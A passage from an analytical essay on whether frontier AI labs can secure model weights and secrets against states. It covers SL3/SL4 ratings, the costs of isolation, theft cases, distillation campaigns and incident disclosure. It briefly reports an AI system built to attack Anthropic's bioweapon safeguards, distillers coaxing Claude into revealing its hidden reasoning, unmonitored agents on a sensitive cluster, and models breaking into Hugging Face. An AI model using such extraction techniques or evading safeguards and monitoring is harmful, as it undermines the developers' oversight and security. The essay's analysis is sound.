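Estimates for SL4 are even scarcer. Karnofsky thought that protecting Anthropic's weights from state-backed programmes within two years might mean pausing development, possibly for years. That is an estimate of time, not money, and it depends on how early a company starts. If developers had begun a five-year programme when Ladish gave the talk, they would now be past the halfway point. Anthropic started its moonshots more than two years after the talk. The company may be right that it can't have isolated networks by 2028, and part of the reason may be that it didn't start in 2024.

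Security work may also have become cheaper since 2024. Anthropic built an AI system to attack the company's defences against requests for help with biological weapons, and compared it with people who had searched for flaws in return for rewards. The system beat the best human result in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the people had needed weeks or months. Those defences do not protect model weights. Similar tools could search a company's networks for weaknesses, but attackers can build them too.

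Money doesn't guarantee success against a state. Ladish's example was the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone, but China stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and using them to reach others. AI companies have the same problem with their cloud providers and chip suppliers.

Extra effort achieves more against less capable attackers. Lapsus$, a hacking group that Ladish described as not far from a bunch of teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022. The group got into Nvidia by tricking people and then moved through the company's network, without using any zero-days. Better routine security practices might have stopped it. A company that fails to stop attackers like these can't blame the powers of states.

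The main drawback of the higher security levels is probably slower research. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies would have to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what staff can access. Mehta notes that such measures could slow model development.

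The case for isolation depends heavily on how much it slows research. If it made Anthropic's research 10% slower, the company would lose about 37 days of progress every year, slightly less than the six-week delay it accepted in November. If isolation halved the speed of research, Anthropic would lose six months a year, and a lead of seven to ten months over Chinese developers would soon disappear. The companies could reasonably accept the smaller loss and refuse the larger one, but outsiders don't know which is closer to the truth.

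How much isolating a model would hurt a company also depends on what the company uses it for. Customers have to be able to reach the models they pay for, so a company can't put every copy on an isolated network without giving up its business. Isolating a model that no customer uses, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would inconvenience the company's researchers but wouldn't reduce its sales.

### Whether a company can afford to slow down alone

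The companies mainly reply that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Anthropic relied on this argument in version 3.0, and Ladish, speaking from outside the company, called the problem a tragedy of the commons.

In his November essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is too slow. Amodei expects smaller research projects, which have continued, to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

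Anthropic can bear a six-week delay. Amodei estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a competitor that kept working would become about 17% more efficient in six weeks, roughly the gain from one of the small improvements that every frontier company regularly finds. The competitor might gain more now that AI is speeding up research. Nobody can tell whether the delay has hurt Anthropic, because the model doesn't exist yet.

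Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, slowing down alone can't be as ruinous as the reply suggests, since Anthropic is still among the leaders. But companies tend to choose sacrifices they can survive. Anthropic's experience shows that a leading developer can survive losing weeks, but not whether it could survive losing the years that Karnofsky had in mind.

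Amodei thinks that a careful company can also lead others to be more careful. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This may work poorly for security, because much of it is secret. A job applicant can see that a company publishes its safety research but can't see how well it guards its weights.

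The reply also treats all rivals alike, although a foreign state that might steal the model differs from a domestic competitor that won't. Suppose that an American company is nine months ahead of a Chinese one, and that China has a 50% chance of stealing its model and wiping out the lead. The company's lead then averages 4.5 months. If it gives up three months to cut the chance of theft to 20%, it has an 80% chance of keeping a six-month lead, which averages 4.8 months, slightly more than if it had not slowed down. If the same protection took four months, the average would drop to four months, and the company would do better not to slow down.

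This calculation leaves out OpenAI, Google and other domestic competitors, who gain ground on the company during those three months whether or not China steals anything. If one of them has an equally good model and guards it badly, China can steal that one instead. A company can therefore have good reason not to slow down alone, even if it has good reason to slow down together with its competitors. American rules would deal with the domestic part of the problem but would not slow down developers in China.

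Anthropic has decided not to use a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable AI during the model's first 14 days. Rojas reports that Amodei recommends a wait of more than 60 days in legislation that would bind every company. The precaution is aimed at runaway automated research, not theft, but the difference suggests that competition makes Anthropic wait at least six weeks less than it thinks the whole industry should.

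## Where the three readings part, and what the evidence shows

All three readings can be partly true of the same company. It might be unable to stop an all-out state operation, spend too little on stopping lesser ones, and gain influence in Washington by talking about both. The readings differ more sharply over particular facts, such as what thieves have already taken and whether companies disclose incidents that embarrass them.

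### Whether the admissions are accurate

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) says the newspaper got the ratings from two people who knew the results. Rosen, the former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what it takes to stop a state like China.

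ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) and other accounts repeated the ratings over the next two days, but they relied on the Financial Times, so they add no independent support. Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the story. The public evidence for the ratings is therefore the word of two unnamed people and of Rosen, who may have drawn on the same assessments.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because an outsider can miss security gaps as easily as undisclosed controls. Before August, for example, few outsiders could have known that an Anthropic employee was running unmonitored AI agents on a highly sensitive cluster. Anthropic could settle the matter by giving an assessor access to its internal systems and publishing the overall rating without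 the details.

Anthropic conceded in August that no frontier developer meets its standard for stopping sophisticated insiders and states. If that standard is roughly SL4, Anthropic and the assessors agree that the company falls short of SL4 and disagree only about whether it reaches SL3.

That disagreement may partly reflect the gap between SL3 and Anthropic's own ASL-3, which doesn't require protection against many insiders. A company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall just short of SL3 because it isn't secure enough against its own engineers.

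The ratings also cast doubt on Amodei's view in 2023 that Anthropic's measures would hold against a less determined state, though nothing since then suggests that he was wrong about a state's top-priority operation. If a far larger and richer Anthropic is at or below SL3 in 2026, the 150-person company of 2023 was very probably not at SL4. Amodei may have meant only a casual attempt by a state, which SL3 defences might stop. Otherwise he overestimated his company's security, whereas a leader trying to win sympathy would be expected to understate it.

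A low rating confirms that the companies are vulnerable but doesn't explain why. Unlike the two levels above it, SL3 doesn't depend on specialised hardware, and a company can reach it without secret intelligence or new inventions. So if Anthropic and OpenAI are below SL3, the powers of foreign governments can't explain why they haven't reached it. Rapid growth might, since every new data centre and supplier has to meet the same standard, but the companies decide how fast to grow.

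Even without the leaked ratings, there is strong evidence that the companies are as vulnerable as they say, including Anthropic's own report and RAND's published judgement about SL5. The cause is less certain. The gap below SL3 seems to come from too little effort, as Neuberger charged, but the ratings don't measure how hard it would be to get from SL3 to SL5. Rosen seems to blame both a lack of effort and the difficulty of the task, since she wants stricter measures from the companies but, as Mehta reports, also thinks they need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government.

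### What thieves have taken

The best-documented theft of AI secrets happened at Google. According to the 2024 indictment, a software engineer named Linwei Ding copied material from confidential files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 500 files over about a year, starting in May 2022, without Google noticing. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, on charges that did not concern model weights.

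The case confirms that an insider can take valuable AI secrets from a company with excellent security. Shortly before the charges became public, Hassabis called Google's defences the best of any company. He may well have been right, because defences that stop hackers do little to stop an employee from copying secrets into a notes app.

The break-in at OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023 is less certain evidence. The intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Managers believed the hacker was a private individual, but no court has tested that belief.

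A more recent case at OpenAI is in court and has no verdict yet. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes a criminal complaint against an engineer whom the company has since fired. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference-room television. The room had no camera then, but cameras elsewhere had recorded the engineer near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television, according to the FBI.

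He is charged with trying to intercept conversations, and the complaint doesn't state what he wanted to do with them. *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (CBS News, 2026) reports that prosecutors have since alleged that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, and that a Saudi military official had bought his family's plane tickets. He was out on bond by late November, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

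OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover what people said in the room, which the recorder was there to capture. If some algorithmic secrets are as short as Amodei says, a recording of one meeting could reveal several of them.

Distillation has left far more evidence than any of these cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns against Claude to seven companies based in China and gives figures for five of them. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer. The daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

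| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, but it doesn't measure how much ability the companies copied. Moonshot, for example, was passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Of the other two companies, SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from resellers, and MiniMax allegedly obtained them by running its own reselling service through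 a shell company.

Most of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the working it does before answering. Anthropic hides the raw reasoning and returns a coded reference instead, which its systems use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the full text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find which would extract the reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

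Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it has lobbied for government help against distillation. US officials and lawmakers have backed the general claim. The NSA, FBI and CISA issued their warning the same month, and in November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Neither the warning nor the finding is fully independent, because the companies under attack hold most of the evidence.

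There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that these Chinese companies did not have Claude's weights in mid-2026. A company with a copy of the model could have generated Claude's full reasoning without thousands of fake accounts or the risk that Anthropic would notice. But it might still have preferred to use Anthropic's chips instead of its own. An intelligence agency with a stolen copy might also have kept it from commercial developers to avoid exposing the theft.

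The lack of a public case is generally weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and a state has strong reasons to keep quiet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen such a model, and a 25% chance that the public would know by now if one had. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 43%.

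The public evidence on theft supports the companies' warnings about staff and secrets more than their warnings about weights, and it gives some support to the view that the companies could do more. Ding used a notes app, the alleged spy at OpenAI used a recorder in a room with no camera, and the distillers used the service Anthropic sells to the public. None of these cases is known to have involved a zero-day or anything else that only a state could manage. But clumsy attacks are the most likely to be caught, so better ones may have succeeded undetected.

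Zhipu's behaviour suggests that a company's own efforts can make a difference, at least against distillation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, which had stronger safeguards around hacking. Zhipu gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. The episode also shows the limit of one company's efforts, since Zhipu could turn to another company's model.

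### What the companies disclose about actual incidents

If the admissions mainly serve the companies' interests, we would expect their leaders to talk freely about spies in general but say little about particular failures. The timing of disclosures is a rough test of this. The table covers cases where a company's own security failed or an employee turned against it.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
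|---|---|
| Break-in at OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | News reports, about 15 months after managers told staff |
| Draft material about Claude Mythos and code for Claude Code, March 2026 | Outsiders found both in the open |
| Contractors' use of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A news report within weeks; a fuller account from Anthropic in August |
| Unmonitored AI agents on a sensitive Anthropic cluster | Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report |
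| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI took responsibility days later |
| Recorder in an OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | A criminal complaint 13 days after the discovery; OpenAI confirmed it |

In five of the six rows, an outsider made at least part of the story public before the company did, though the company might have disclosed it anyway. OpenAI gave the recorder to the FBI, and announcing the find at once could have warned the suspect. The complaint did not name OpenAI, which confirmed that it was the company involved on the day the case became public. In the Hugging Face case, *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an attack that the victim detected and announced on 16 July without identifying who was behind it. OpenAI could perhaps have delayed longer than it did.

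OpenAI's silence about the forum break-in is harder to excuse, because there was no arrest that disclosure could have jeopardized. OpenAI has disclosed incidents much faster since then, although in both 2026 cases someone else had already made the incident public.

Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026 were accidents rather than thefts. Fortune reported that the company had left draft material about Mythos, then unannounced, in a publicly accessible data store. *AI #162*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, then listed a leak of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That program runs on customers' computers, so the leak exposed neither model weights nor the methods used to train them. Both leaks still embarrassed Anthropic, which warns about espionage, because its material got out without any spying.

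The contractors' access to Mythos Preview is a mixed case. Bloomberg reported unauthorised use of the model in April, apparently in the same incident, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret. But in August Anthropic volunteered how long the contractors had gone unnoticed, which made the company look worse.

The disclosure of the unmonitored agents is the clearest example of a company volunteering a failure. Nobody outside the company appears to have known about them, so a company that cared only about its image would have left the episode out.

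Anthropic's report on distillation is less damaging to the company. It concedes that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around one of Anthropic's controls, and that Alibaba used one set of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. But the report is mostly about what other people did wrong. It also tells readers that Chinese companies worked hard to copy Claude, which makes the product look good and supports Anthropic's requests for help. Anthropic gave these attacks far more space than it has given to failures of its own security.

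Anthropic's stock market filing falls somewhere in between. Constantin quotes the company as telling investors that people using false identities "have been" applying for jobs there, and that state-backed groups or competitors could pressure staff after they join. The filing presents the applications as fact rather than as a possible risk, but doesn't disclose whether any of the applicants were hired.

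Some weaknesses become known because companies or researchers look for them. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports that people in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's product. Such programmes usually reward outsiders for finding flaws, so a participating company accepts the risk of bad headlines in return for better security. The break-in is little evidence of whether a spy could reach the weights behind ChatGPT.

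Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. The grade combines ten indicators, so it doesn't directly measure how a company handles a break-in. But it fits the pattern in the admissions, in which Anthropic disclosed the most.

The record moderately supports the suspicion that OpenAI discloses only what it has to. The support is weaker for Anthropic, because some of its disclosures hurt it and brought no obvious benefit. Neither company has backed up the most serious claim with an example. In 2025 Amodei said that spies might be succeeding in stealing the industry's $100 million secrets, but Anthropic has not publicly described a case in which they succeeded or came close. It may know of none, or an investigation may prevent it from describing one.

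### Whether the companies act on their warnings

A leader who didn't believe in the threat would have little reason to pay for protection against it. Constantin, drawing on the Financial Times, describes measures that go well beyond publicity. OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and in August 2025 it hired a man who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI to run its corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

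Meta may be the most telling example, because it has never said that a state could steal its weights. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Few outsiders know about these restrictions, so Meta gets no credit for them in Washington. It probably accepts the inconvenience because it thinks someone might steal its research.

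These measures make it hard to argue that the companies invented the threat, but they don't show that the companies are doing enough. A turnstile costs very little compared with training a model, and neither a turnstile nor a former FBI agent slows research the way isolated networks would. Even companies that underspend on security would buy the cheap protections first. OpenAI had already hired its security chief when someone hid a recorder in a room with no camera, though its staff found the device within days.

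Measures that require real sacrifices reveal more about a company's priorities. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model for six weeks, partly to protect the weights, is the best evidence that it will make such sacrifices for security. Its decision in May to postpone work on isolated networks is evidence against this, although the company had a sensible reason.

The companies' promises, by contrast, have weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that even the leaders in safety practices, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were retreating from earlier commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise of ASL-4 security while still adding to its existing controls. A company would behave this way if it were improving its security but doubted it could reach a given standard, or if it wanted to improve only as fast as was convenient. The policy change doesn't show which is true of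 Anthropic.

The companies' conduct is therefore strong evidence that their leaders believe what they say. It fits somewhat better with the view that the companies could do more than with the view that they have reached a limit, because most of the measures they have adopted don't slow research much. The evidence on this second point is only moderate, since companies keep their most important security work secret.

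### What each reading predicts

Better evidence would come from watching what happens when the government changes what it offers or demands.

| Government action | If the limit is real | If the statements serve the companies' interests | If the companies are choosing to spend too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers classified warnings and expert testers, in return for vetting and inspections | Companies accept the conditions, and their security improves where the help applies | Companies take the help and lobby against the conditions | Companies take the help, but security improves only where they also spend more |
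| Requires SL4 of every American frontier developer by a fixed date, with no extra help | Companies spend heavily but get stuck on equipment or intelligence they can't obtain | Companies support the rule in general and seek exemptions, light penalties or terms that suit them | Companies complain about the cost and then comply |
| Does neither | Security improves slowly despite heavy spending | Admissions become more frequent when laws or subsidies are under discussion | Security improves after scares, or when customers and rivals force the issue |

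The companies' requests to Washington partly test these predictions. In 2025 OpenAI asked for help without binding rules, which fits the self-interested reading, but it has since called for compulsory security, so its interests or its views have changed. Anthropic's 2026 proposal has no penalty for weak security, which looks partly self-interested, although officials often write flexible rules for good reasons when technology changes fast.

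Amodei's bluntest admission doesn't fit the self-interested reading, because he wasn't asking the government for anything when he made it in 2023. A critic could treat his 2025 remark about $100 million secrets as lobbying, but would need another explanation for the 2023 admission.

Nobody has tried a binding SL4 requirement, which would be the best test of whether companies can't secure themselves better or choose not to. If OpenAI and Anthropic met it within two years without secret intelligence, their leaders could hardly keep saying that only government help would keep out ordinary state operations. If they spent billions and still failed because they lacked warnings or hardware that only a government could supply, Neuberger's charge would look much weaker. The result could still mislead, because suppliers might start selling the necessary hardware during those two years for unrelated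 reasons, or companies might learn to satisfy inspectors without becoming much harder to steal from.

Before any law passed, an assessor with full access could record why a company lacks each missing SL3 or SL4 measure: it couldn't buy the measure, hadn't finished installing it, or had decided that it would slow research too much. The findings would support the companies if nobody sells most of the missing measures. If the companies had considered and postponed most of them, the shortfall would be a choice, and possibly a reasonable one. Anthropic's tests of its isolated prototype should already provide some of the necessary figures.

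Google DeepMind would make a useful comparison, because the reported ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much younger than Google and have had to build their defences while growing very fast. If the same assessors rated Google DeepMind at SL4, with no more government help than its rivals get, that would suggest the other two companies are limited by their age and priorities. If Google were also rated at SL3, despite its large security staff and its own chips and data centres, it would be much easier to believe that a company can't reach SL4 by itself.
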